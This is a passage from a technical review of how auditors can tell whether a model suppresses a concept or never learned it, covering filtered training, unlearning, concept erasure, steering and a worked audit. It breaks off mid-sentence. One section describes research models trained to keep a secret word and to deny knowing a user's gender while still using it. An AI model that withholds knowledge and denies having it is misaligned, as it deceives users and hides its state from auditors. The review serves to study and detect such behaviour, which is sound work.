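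Suppression or imitation could explain the remaining case, in which the model has learned a concept and can produce it but now does so a fifth as often. If the fine-tuning examples mention sundials in 0.2 percent of garden descriptions, the later version mentions them at the same rate as the examples, so its rate ratio is 0.2 against the earlier version and 1 against the fine-tuning data. If the examples mention sundials in 1 percent of descriptions, simple imitation can't explain the drop. The auditor should then check whether human raters, or an automated system trained on their ratings, gave lower scores to answers that mentioned sundials.

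Sampling enough descriptions may be impractical for a rarer concept. The auditor can instead give both versions the same human-written descriptions, stop at points where the text is about to name an ornament, and compare the probability each version assigns to "sundial". This requires no sampling, and answer length no longer matters. However, it misses synonyms and any tendency to steer a description away from ornaments before that point. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* includes a related test that finds the tokens on which two models' predictions differ most, and these were mainly differences in formatting. An auditor with a concept in mind can avoid that problem by comparing only the words that express it.

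## Experiments on models whose history is known

An auditor may conclude that an ordinary model suppresses a concept, but outsiders can rarely check the conclusion because they don't know what the model learned or what later training did to it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models themselves. They filter a concept out of the training data so that the model never learns it, let a model learn a concept and then try to remove it, or train a model to withhold a concept it knows. A useful test for suppression should give different results for a filtered concept and a withheld one. If it doesn't, it can't distinguish absence from suppression in an ordinary model either.

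### Filtering a subject out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents on areas of biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. This excluded 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which restored nearly half of them.

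They also made circuit-broken models, which have learned the subject but can no longer use what they learned. To make them, they gave the unfiltered model extra training that changes its activations on text about the subject until they are perpendicular to what they were before, while leaving its activations on other text alone.

To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, so the researchers kept only the 868 questions that other language models could not guess from the answer choices alone. In a harder version with 1,076 questions, the model never saw the choices side by side, and the researchers compared the probability it gave to each. The filtered models scored about at chance on the harder version. The circuit-broken models did slightly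 worse than the filtered ones on multiple choice and slightly better on the harder version. Neither treatment harmed general knowledge much. From the models' responses alone, an auditor would have had little basis for saying which models had never learned the subject.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. That text amounts to only 0.06 percent of the original training data, so a model that starts with almost no knowledge of the subject would be expected to learn it slowly.

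Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles gives a cleaner comparison, because those articles can't teach the missing facts. Any facts that return must already have been in the weights. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of the subject, and the filtered models' scores did not change.

When a question came with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well, because they lacked the facts but could still read about them. The circuit-broken models still failed. An auditor could adapt this test by explaining a concept in the prompt. A model with no sundials in its training data could probably describe one from a good definition, but a model whose processing of the concept is disrupted might not.

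The filtered models also help identify tests that give false alarms. When the researchers directly manipulated these models' internal activity, their multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their scores on the harder version did not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the manipulation made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general. Training on documents with deliberately false claims about the subject also often raised the scores. Without a model known to lack the knowledge, an auditor could easily have mistaken either rise for evidence of hidden knowledge.

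### How quickly removed knowledge returns

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget something. A natural test of whether it worked compares two training times. Let $T_{\text{new}}$ be the number of steps a fresh model needs to learn the material and $T_{\text{back}}$ the number the unlearned model needs to recover it. If $T_{\text{back}}$ is much smaller than $T_{\text{new}}$, the unlearned model presumably kept some of the material.

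Models often recover unlearned material quickly. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports that image generators recovered rapidly after short-term forgetting but notably less well after long-term forgetting. In language models, *BLUR* (2025) found that retraining restored more of the forgotten material when the new text overlapped more with it, though even loosely related text had some effect.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks in which the target is a logical clause that researchers can look for in the weights. Erased clauses could reappear after training on unrelated ones. In every case, nearly all of the weight change during recovery lay along the same line as the change during erasure. Recovery therefore mostly reversed the erasure, which suggests that the erasure had moved the weights without destroying what they encoded.

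A slow return is much harder to interpret. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a network on an artificial grammar with rules at several levels, then fine-tuned it on a version with half of the alternative rules deleted. They then retrained it on the full grammar, in which the deleted rules account for half of the choices, and counted the steps until it used them at least 45 percent of the time. Recovery took longer at every level after longer fine-tuning. At the lowest level, it took longer than learning the same rules from random weights, because the network first had to undo the suppression.

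So $T_{\text{back}}$ can exceed $T_{\text{new}}$ even for a concept the model had once learned well. An auditor can treat a fast return as evidence that the model had kept the concept, but a slow return doesn't show that the model never learned it. The result also means that suppression is a matter of degree, because the same rules become gradually harder to recover as fine-tuning continues, with no obvious point at which they go from suppressed to absent.

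The format of the retraining text matters too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text about other entities in a similar format restored the missing information, while text about the forgotten entities in a different format did not. This is somewhat at odds with the finding in *BLUR* that overlap with the forgotten material speeds recovery, unless some of that overlap was in format. Some of the apparent recovery might also come from practice at answering questions of a certain form. Retraining a filtered model in the same way would show how much, since it can gain the practice but has no forgotten facts to recover.

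### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which erasing a concept from an image generator might work. In avoidance, the model could still draw the concept but steers away from it when a prompt names it. In destruction, training lowers the likelihood of images of the concept. The prompt still directs the model towards the concept, but the model can't draw it and produces something close to it instead.

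Researchers used seven published methods to erase ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. When a prompt named the erased concept, a classifier found it in at most 4.4 percent of the images for every method, so all seven had succeeded by that test. The researchers then tried inputs optimised to bring the concept back, and also gave the edited models partly generated images from the original model. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the concept for four of the methods.

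| Erasure method | Concept named in prompt | Optimised input | Beginnings of a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (edits the weights that link words to images) | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-u (fine-tunes the image network) | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO (also trains against prompts that still work) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent (directly lowers the concept's likelihood) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

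UCE appears to make the model avoid a concept, while gradient ascent appears to destroy it. Lu and colleagues say that the division is not absolute. STEREO, for example, withstood optimised inputs about as well as a destructive method would, but the concept came back in a fifth of the images when the model received a partly formed image.

The methods that removed concepts most thoroughly also did the most damage elsewhere. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between success with optimised inputs and accuracy on unrelated concepts is 0.93. Part of the apparent removal of the church concept may therefore be a general loss of ability.

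These tests can also overstate how much a model has retained. An optimised input may itself carry information about the concept, and a picture that the unedited generator began as a church already contains the outline of one. Testing a generator trained without images of churches would show how often the tests succeed without any retained knowledge, which would make the percentages in the table much easier to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues used the filtered language models as this kind of baseline.

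Lu and colleagues also increased the strength of the erasure and looked at what the models drew in place of the erased concept. Models erased with gradient ascent tended to draw one consistent replacement, while those erased with ESD-u drew more varied images. Near misses like Kandinsky's on prompts for bird feeders could therefore also come from a model that had learned the concept well and then gone through destructive training.

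### Secret words

None of the experiments so far shows how features behave in a model that knows a concept but withholds it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built such models, based on the party game Taboo. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the chat model Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word, such as "smile" or "moon". The training conversations consisted of hints about the word and replies to wrong guesses. The word never appeared in them, so each model had to infer it and learned never to say it.

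The models never produced the secret word when asked for it directly. A second language model guessed the word from the hints in a single response 54.5 percent of the time, so the models giving the hints clearly used the word's meaning.

Cywiński and colleagues then examined the model's internals, first with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the next-word prediction the model would make if it stopped there. In one response, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37 of the model's 42, although the model never wrote the word. In an autoencoder at layer 32, the feature for "smile" also fired strongly on several tokens of a response that did not contain the word.

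The signal was less reliable across all the models and prompts. The secret word's feature ranked first among roughly 16,000 in 12 percent of responses and in the top five in 35 percent. Five features picked at random would include it about 0.03 percent of the time. But the ranking used each feature's average activity over the response, which can hide a feature that fires strongly on only a few tokens. For example, a general-purpose feature active on every token at strength 5 would average 5, while the secret word's feature, active on one token in ten at strength 40, would average 4. The general-purpose feature would rank higher even though the secret word's feature is the informative one.

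A follow-up study corrected for this. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, multiplied each feature's average activity by a term that favours features that are rare in ordinary text:

$$\text{score}(i) = \bar{f}_i \,\ln\frac{1}{\nu_i}$$

Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the average activity in the response and $\nu_i$ is the firing frequency in a general collection of text. If the general feature fires on 90 percent of ordinary tokens, its score is $5 \times 0.105$, or 0.5. If the secret word's feature fires on one in 1,000, its score is $4 \times 6.9$, or 28. A low firing frequency in general text makes the feature's activity in this conversation stand out.

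A feature for smiles might fire on hints about smiling in any model, so its firing alone isn't evidence of a withheld concept. To control for this, researchers in the follow-up study extracted the same information from the original chat model and gave it to a small language model acting as auditor. This generally didn't improve the auditor's guesses and sometimes made them worse, whereas information from the secret-keeping models did help. The signal therefore depended on what the fine-tuned models had learned and did not come from the text alone.

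The signal also depended on what the model was doing. A model asked directly for the secret can refuse without representing the word, and Cywiński and colleagues found that the model represented the secret in only a fraction of its responses to such requests. Nearly every technique failed on the Taboo models in this setting. An auditor who counted firings only on refusals would find a low rate for a concept that the same model uses constantly when it gives hints.

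Another of their models assumed that the user was a woman (or, in a second version, a man), gave advice to match, and denied knowing the user's gender. The output comparisons in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* missed a hidden assumption of this kind. In examples that the researchers say they chose for clarity, features related to women were active while the model denied knowing the user's gender. Internal signals raised the auditor's success rate here too, although the most effective techniques used only the model's text.

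### Which kinds of suppression lower firing

In the Taboo models, suppression acts late, after the network has represented and used the word, so a rarely firing feature is not the sign to look for.

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a fully known mechanism. It trains an autoencoder on the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using labels to tie each concept to a single feature. To block a concept during image generation, the software checks whether the feature's activity is above its average. If it is, the software multiplies the activity by a negative number before passing the activations on, which pushes the image away from the concept. The generator's weights never change, and the block is fully reversible.

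This block can act only when the feature fires. An auditor who counted firings just before the block would find the concept active, at least in the early steps of each picture, although it hardly ever appeared in the finished images. One who ran the same autoencoder on the activations just after the block would find the feature almost silent. (Later steps start from a picture with less of the concept in it, so the first count might also drop as the picture develops.)

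Circuit breaking should have the opposite effect on the count, because it changes the representation itself. Suppose an autoencoder describes the activations before and after the treatment as $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$ and $x' = \sum_i f_i' d_i$, and that the feature directions $d_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Then

$$x \cdot x' = \sum_i f_i f_i'$$

If the treatment works as intended, this product is zero. Feature activities are never negative, so the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. Every feature that fired on the text before the treatment must therefore stop firing on it afterwards. Real feature directions are not exactly perpendicular and the treatment is imperfect, so some firing would probably remain, but a sharp drop is still the expected sign of this kind of suppression.

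A model that never learned a subject may also show more firing than one that suppresses it. The filtered models could understand passages about biology they had never been trained on, while the circuit-broken models could not. If features for the simpler concepts that make up the subject fire when a model understands such a passage, they should fire more in the filtered models.

The sundial example shows what an auditor could expect from each history. The table gives the share of garden descriptions in which a perfect feature would fire while the model writes them.

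| Model's history | Sundials in training text | Sundials in outputs | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered out of training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare in training, never suppressed | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Suppressed before the layer under study | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Suppressed after the layer under study | 1% | 0.2% | about 1% |

Among forms of suppression, only early suppression is expected to make a feature fire rarely. It includes circuit breaking, training that destroys the representation, and habits that keep the model from reaching the concept. A naturally rare concept gives the same low count as any of these.

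A feature that fires much more often than its concept appears in the model's output is better evidence of suppression than a feature that rarely fires. It is still not proof, because any model's sundial feature may fire a little when "sundial" would be a reasonable next word but the model writes "fountain" instead. The auditor would need to know how large this gap usually is for similar concepts that nobody has suppressed.

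### How the test models were made

Results from a few specially built models may depend on how the researchers built them. Cywiński and colleagues found this in their own follow-up study. In an earlier draft, they had trained the Taboo models without any unrelated conversations, which biased the models' activations towards the secret and made techniques that looked inside the models work unrealistically well. For the published version, they added ten unrelated examples for every one about the secret. The original 20 models were also trained only on the game, so the 12 and 35 percent figures for them may be too high as well.

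In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence systematically by building 61 small models with harmless quirks. (A model organism is a model trained to have a particular flaw so that researchers can study it.) Some stated false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They instilled each quirk in seven ways, including fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on invented documents, and altering a small part of the data in the model's original preference training. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

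Despite this matching, some quirks were much easier to find than others. One technique used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk in 41 percent of attempts on average. The rate was only 11 percent for models that had acquired the quirk in their original preference training, the most realistic of the seven training methods. When the researchers trained new models to imitate the outputs of the first ones, the technique's average success rate fell to 16 percent.

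Rankings could reverse between neighbouring layers. For the submarine quirk, Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference between each model's activations and its predecessor's, and measured how much probability fell on relevant words. At the last layer, that probability was 0.69 for one of the models trained on example conversations and 0.03 for the one with altered preference training. One layer earlier, the figures were 0.003 and 0.012, so the second model looked easier to read.

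Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so these gaps are not just noise between training runs. Adding unrelated data, the correction that mattered for the Taboo models, had no consistent effect here. It made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about equally easy in four, so it is not a general remedy.

Autoencoder features did badly. The researchers took the features whose activity had increased most compared with the original model, up to 150 of them, and had a language model judge how many had labels related to the quirk. On prompts about unrelated topics, only one of twelve models scored above the noise threshold, with 0.062 against 0.057. Since the threshold was the 95th percentile of scores that noise alone would give, the chance that at least one of twelve independent scores exceeds it is

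$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$$

A single success is therefore about what we would expect if the features carried no information. All five submarine models cleared the threshold on prompts about military topics, but an auditor would already need to suspect the topic to choose such prompts. These results come from one ready-made dictionary and models with about a billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly.

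The quirks in this study are behaviours that training added. A suppressed concept would presumably be harder to find with the same method, since a ranking of the features that increased most can't include a feature that became less active. The researchers also matched each quirk's strength across training methods and did not vary it, so their results do not show how much easier a strong quirk is to detect than a weak one.

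### The two-factor experiment

Researchers would have to vary rarity and suppression independently in the same model to find out whether firing frequency distinguishes a suppressed concept from a rare one. Sreelatha and colleagues varied only rarity when they tested firing frequency on artificial data. The Taboo models vary neither, because every secret word is a common noun and every model suppresses its word completely.

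A small language model trained from scratch would be enough. Suppose its training text includes many short descriptions of gardens, and the researchers add 160 ornaments with made-up names that appear in no other text. They assign each ornament a frequency in the descriptions (1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125 percent) and a degree of suppression (none, or a reduction by a factor of two, four or eight). This gives 16 combinations with ten ornaments each. After the main training, a second round reduces each suppressed ornament's rate in the outputs by its assigned factor, and the researchers verify this. The second round also includes the unsuppressed ornaments, with a target of no change, because any further training can alter when features fire.

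Four of the combinations lead to the same output rate:

| Frequency in training text | Suppression | Frequency in outputs | Ornaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | eightfold | 0.125% | 10 |
| 0.5% | fourfold | 0.125% | 10 |
| 0.25% | twofold | 0.125% | 10 |
| 0.125% | none | 0.125% | 10 |

The experiment would test whether firing frequency can show which of these 40 ornaments were suppressed, since output counts alone can't. The researchers would pair every suppressed ornament in the table with every unsuppressed one and record the share of pairs in which the suppressed ornament's feature fires less often. Guessing would be right half the time. In 50,000 descriptions, each ornament would appear about 62 times, enough to measure its output rate to within roughly 13 percent.

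If the suppression acts before the layer under study, the features of all 40 ornaments should fire about equally often, and the score should be close to 50 percent. If it acts after that layer, the suppressed ornaments' features should fire two to eight times as often as the others, so the rule that low firing means suppression would be wrong for nearly every pair. Dividing each feature's firing frequency by its ornament's output rate would give a much better rule if the suppression acts after the layer, but one no better than guessing if it acts before.

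Several precautions would keep the result from depending on something else:

- Researchers should save a copy of the model from before the suppression and ask it for each ornament directly. Ornaments it can't describe were weakly learned, and their later absence says little about suppression.
- An ornament without a feature should count as a failure. Rare concepts often lack one, so leaving these cases out would make the method look better than it is.
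- The experiment needs more than one kind of suppression, at least one that trains the model only on its outputs and one that changes its representations, as circuit breaking does. Given how much the method of construction mattered for the quirks, a result from one recipe might not carry over to another.
- Repeating the training with the ornaments reassigned would prevent an easily learned name from always having the same frequency.

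The recent paper *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* comes close to this design, because its researchers know every rule that the network learned and can set how long the suppression lasts. Researchers could turn a study of that kind into the two-factor experiment by varying how often each rule occurs in the first round of training and counting how often the features for the deleted rules fire. A partial version needs no new training. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, including one that never learned a subject and one that learned it before circuit breaking. Anyone with a suitable autoencoder could run both on the same text and compare how often the relevant features fire.

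## Interventions on a model whose history is unknown

An auditor who doesn't know a model's history can still test the model by prompting it for the concept, strengthening the concept's feature, or switching off parts of the network that seem to make the feature fire less often. The first test requires only the ability to send prompts. The other two require access to the model's activations and an autoencoder trained on them. A reader model's features can't be used because they belong to a different network.

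### Asking for the concept

As in the sundial example, most direct requests should succeed unless the model learned the concept badly or suppresses it strongly. Success is therefore evidence against weak learning, but mild suppression remains possible. Failure could also mean that the auditor made too few attempts or tried too few wordings. If a model draws an object in 5 percent of attempts, 20 attempts will all fail 36 percent of the time, and 100 attempts only 0.6 percent of the time. Repeating one prompt with new seeds (random starting points for generation) doesn't help if the wording is the problem. If only one wording in ten works, an auditor who uses a single wording has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing, however many seeds they try. With 30 independently chosen wordings, that chance falls to 4 percent.

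The seed can matter as much as the prompt's wording. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and checked them with a classifier. For the quarter of classes that were rarest in the training captions, the classifier recognised only about half of the images. Many of these classes, such as pay phones and oxygen masks, had thousands of training examples, which one would expect to be enough.

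Samuel and colleagues suspected that a model learns to produce a common object from almost any starting noise, but a rare one from only a few starting points. To find those points, they adjusted the noise until the output resembled a handful of real pictures of the object, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For 30 classes with fewer than 10,000 training examples, human raters preferred the resulting images 69 percent of the time and those from a model fine-tuned on real pictures 16 percent of the time. They preferred neither in the remaining 15 percent. This method does more than prompt the model, because the search can carry information from the reference pictures into the noise. However, it gave poor results for objects with only a few training examples, so the pictures could not make up for the lack of training data.

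### Abilities that prompts don't reach

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tracked when an ability first appeared in small diffusion models. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. They also tried adding a "blue" component to the vector that specifies what to draw and, separately, asking for an exaggerated blue. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps but not earlier, which suggests that they revealed an existing ability rather than supplying a new one.

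In a test on photographs of celebrities, the model still did not draw women with hats from ordinary prompts after two million training steps. Interventions on its internal representation produced them from about 500,000 steps onward. Incomplete captions made the problem worse. When the researchers hid the word "red" in half of the descriptions of red triangles, exaggerated prompts for a blue triangle worked after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

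Nobody had trained these models to avoid anything. They learned to draw the combination before they learned to connect it with the prompt. If a request fails but an internal intervention succeeds, an auditor has shown that the model has an ability its prompts don't elicit. This can happen without the concept having been suppressed, and poor captions are an obvious alternative cause.

Later work found something similar in larger generators. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied newer models that process text and image together. These models could draw a child riding a swing but had trouble with a carrot riding one. Spreading the internal representations of the prompt's words further apart made the unusual elements appear more clearly, without retraining or reference images. In a test of one prompt with 500 seeds, this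 brought the representation closer to the prompt's meaning for about 75 percent of seeds. Images from the other seeds often still lacked the unusual element, so the researchers added a correction to the method.

Most of these prompts combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways, so the result may not extend to a single object that the model has rarely seen. Jiang and colleagues report a similar limit in their work on prompts such as "a hairy frog". Their method separates the unusual attribute from the ordinary noun but works poorly on abstract words such as "aura".

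### Amplifying a feature

If requests fail, an auditor can try to produce the concept by pushing the model's activations along the feature's direction. With $x$ the activations at a token, $d_i$ the feature's decoder direction and $c$ the strength of the push, the new activations are

$$x' = x + c\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

A related method, clamping, holds the feature's activity at a chosen value $\alpha$. In the version that *Steering LLMs?* uses, the software also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so the change works out as

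$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

The change is largest where the feature was inactive, and setting $\alpha$ to zero turns the feature off. In an image generator, the auditor can modify the representation of the prompt instead of that of the image. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes training an autoencoder on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and strengthening a chosen feature.

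If the model can produce the concept, well-chosen steering toward it should give coherent examples, whether the concept was naturally rare, absent from the prompts, missed by the feature or suppressed. If the model learned the concept only weakly, steering should give fragments or nonsense. If the concept is suppressed, the steering must also be applied after the point where the model blocks the concept, or be strong enough to overcome the block.

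The examples need to contain more than the concept's name. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* points out that amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often without making it reconsider anything. Similarly, amplifying a feature for "sundial" could fill a text with the word even if the model has not learned what a sundial looks like.

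Any large push changes what a model writes, so the auditor needs a control push of equal strength in an unrelated direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show why the strengths have to match. They measured activation vectors with an average length of 1,577 in a Qwen model and 35 in a Llama model, so a push of 10 is substantial in Llama and negligible in Qwen. When they pushed along three Qwen features at once, the combined direction had a length of 1.91, so a joint coefficient of 500 gave a total push of 955, close to that of a single feature at 1,000.

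Suppressing the three features together filled 7 of 72 texts with placeholders, such as recipes without ingredients. Random directions at matched strength did this in 6 of 2,400 texts, so the damage depended on the direction as well as the size of the intervention. The random directions also reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third, so they are a baseline for comparison but not equivalent to no intervention.

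Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that the usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and abnormal length, detected no problems in some conditions where vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of normal. People therefore have to read the steered outputs, and they should not know which came from the feature and which from the random directions.

### How reliable steering is

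When amplifying a feature has no effect, the strength may be wrong. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest push along each feature that raised a chat model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, this push ranged from 2 to 10 among the features that reached the threshold. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, 3 percent of the features in a middle layer and 46 percent in a late layer never reached it at any strength tested. A strong push in the opposite direction along those late-layer features substantially lowered the refusal rate, so they did affect the model's behavior.

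All of these features had already passed a test of whether they affected the model's output, so features chosen only by their labels would presumably do worse. The refusal detector caught only 57.5 percent of refusals, so some features may have needed a smaller push than reported. Features whose directions were similar to many others generally needed a smaller push, which Khan and colleagues attribute to the push also activating those similar features. When a small push works on such a feature, the result is therefore weaker evidence about that feature's own concept.

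Amplifying a feature too strongly can hide what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a Qwen feature labelled as disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of answers to questions about identity included such a disclaimer. At a strength of 1,000 none did, and at 500 the model sometimes answered coherently in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. An auditor who tested only one high strength would have concluded that the feature had nothing to do with disclaimers.

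Choosing which feature to intervene on is also difficult, because a feature that accompanies an output doesn't necessarily cause it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a coefficient estimated from recorded activity with the measured effect of steering. For the features with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the steering effect. Across four sets of tests, the coefficient had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 percent of cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that single features rarely give a stable direction of control, because their effects usually spread over several directions in the output.

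*Steering LLMs?* reports the most favourable results. It matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Features chosen this way steered almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but less well than a prompt asking for the topic. The method excludes tags with fewer than 50 posts, so the results provide little evidence about rare concepts.

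*ESSI* (2026) says that no earlier work on image generators had started from a named concept, searched for its features and tested those same features for both inserting and removing the concept. If pushing on a feature produces coherent examples and random pushes do not, that is good evidence that the model has the ability. Failure to produce them is only weak evidence that the ability is missing until the auditor has tried several features, layers and strengths.

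### Units that respond to absence

Suppression requires something in the model that lowers the concept's rate, so the most direct test is to look for it. Ordinary methods of interpreting a unit (a neuron or a feature) can miss this role because they rely on the inputs on which the unit is most active. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) examines units that encode the absence of a concept, meaning units that become less active when the concept is added to an input. Such a unit needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, and a positive input from something else to keep it active when the concept is absent.

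One study tested three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each unit in a late layer, it took the 100 images that activated the unit most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the unit least. In VGG19, average activity fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random patches and to 0.94 with the least activating ones. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and 0.03, respectively. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where activity fell from −0.14 to −0.18 and −0.24.

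Many of these units seemed to help distinguish similar classes. One unit that was important for recognising border collies was inhibited by features of the Leonberger, another breed of dog. Inhibition between concepts is therefore common in networks that were never trained to suppress anything.

Overlooking what a model infers from a feature's absence can leave a bias partly in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on pictures in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch. A standard correction stopped the classifier from using the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but it still used the patch's absence as a sign of a malignant one. When the researchers put patches on malignant lesions instead, the classifier identified only 17 percent of them. Correcting for absence as well raised this to 43 percent. On pictures without patches, accuracy rose from 77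 to 81 percent, the same as for a model trained without the bias.

These experiments concern what a classifier detects in its input. An auditor of a generator needs to find units that make a concept appear less often in the output, and Hesse and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### Switching off an inhibitor

For a generator, the auditor can define the effect of unit $j$ as

$$E_j = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{unit } j \text{ off}) - P(\text{concept} \mid \text{unit } j \text{ on})$$

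If $E_j$ is positive, the unit normally lowers the concept's rate. The auditor should search on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, as when choosing concepts.

All five explanations predict a rarely firing feature, so observing one hardly changes their relative probabilities. Finding a unit whose removal brings back coherent examples is better evidence of suppression, because it shows that the model can produce the concept and that something in the model was lowering its rate. In the earlier calculation from output counts, weak learning was four times as likely as suppression. Suppose that a search for inhibiting units succeeds in half of suppressed cases and in 2 percent of weakly learned ones. A success then multiplies the odds of suppression by 25. If these are the only two possible explanations, the probability of suppression rises from 20 to 86 percent when the search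 succeeds and falls only to 11 percent when it fails.

A failed search for inhibiting units is weak evidence against suppression, partly because several units may inhibit the same concept. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of their three Qwen features, performance on unrelated tasks was unaffected. It dropped only when they suppressed all three. Inhibiting units could be redundant in the same way, so disabling one might have no effect. The inhibition could also occur in a layer the auditor didn't search, or along a direction that no feature represents.

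If a concept appears more often when a unit is switched off, that doesn't prove the model was trained to suppress it, because an accurate model also needs inhibition to keep rare things rare. Suppose a unit lowers the score of the word "sundial" by 1.61 before the model converts scores into probabilities. For a rare word, this divides the probability by about $e^{1.61}$, or 5, so switching the unit off raises the probability from 0.2 percent to 1 percent. The unit was causing a shortage if "sundial" made up 1 percent of the training text, but it was keeping the model accurate if the word made up 0.2 percent. In the second case, removing the unit makes the word five times too common.

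Removing a unit that promotes a competitor has a similar effect. If the model can no longer write "fountain", it will write "sundial" more often, even though nothing was suppressing that word in particular. The auditor should check whether mentions of other rare ornaments increase as much, and whether removing random units has a comparable effect. If an earlier version of the model is available, the auditor can compare the unit's effect in both versions to see whether later training created the inhibition.

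The table sets out what each explanation predicts when it is the only one at work and people check the outputs.

| Test | Natural rarity | Weak learning | Context mismatch | Missed detection | Suppression | Other reasons for a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the concept without the feature | Still rare | Still rare | Still rare | No longer rare | Still rare | The new method misses it too |
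| Rate ratio in matching contexts | Near 1 | Often below 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Below 1 | Too few sightings |
| Direct request | Succeeds | Mostly fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds if mild, fails if strong | Poor wording, too few seeds |
| Same prompts to an earlier version | Same rate | Same low rate | Same rate | Same rate | Higher rate, if later training is the cause | The suppression is older than both versions |
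| Amplify the feature | Coherent examples | Fragments or nothing | Coherent examples | Coherent examples | Coherent examples, if the push gets past the block | Wrong feature, layer or strength |
| Switch off inhibiting units | Any rise overshoots the reference | No coherent examples | Any rise overshoots the reference | Any rise overshoots the reference | Rises towards the reference | Other units take over |

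### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a chat model writes 50,000 short descriptions of buildings, and a reader-model feature labelled "weathervane" fires on 60 of them. The feature fires on 600 of 50,000 descriptions from the model's published training text, so the apparent rate ratio is 0.10. The auditor tests the possible explanations, starting with the easiest to test.

**Checking the feature.** The auditor knows which concept to look for and can search for it without the feature. Peng and colleagues review a comparison on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on sparse features did no better than those trained on the original activations. They argue that such features are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. The auditor has a language model flag every passage that mentions a device for showing the wind's direction, and people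 check the results, confirming 125 mentions in the model's descriptions and 675 in the training text. The feature had caught 80 percent of the mentions in the training text but only 40 percent of the model's, which often describe "a copper rooster turning on the ridge". The ratio rises to 0.19, so missed detections explain only part of the shortage.

**Match the contexts.** Half of the training descriptions are of rural buildings, and 2.5 percent of these mention a weathervane. The other half are of town buildings, and 0.2 percent do. Only 20 percent of the auditor's prompts asked for a rural building, so a faithful model would mention weathervanes in

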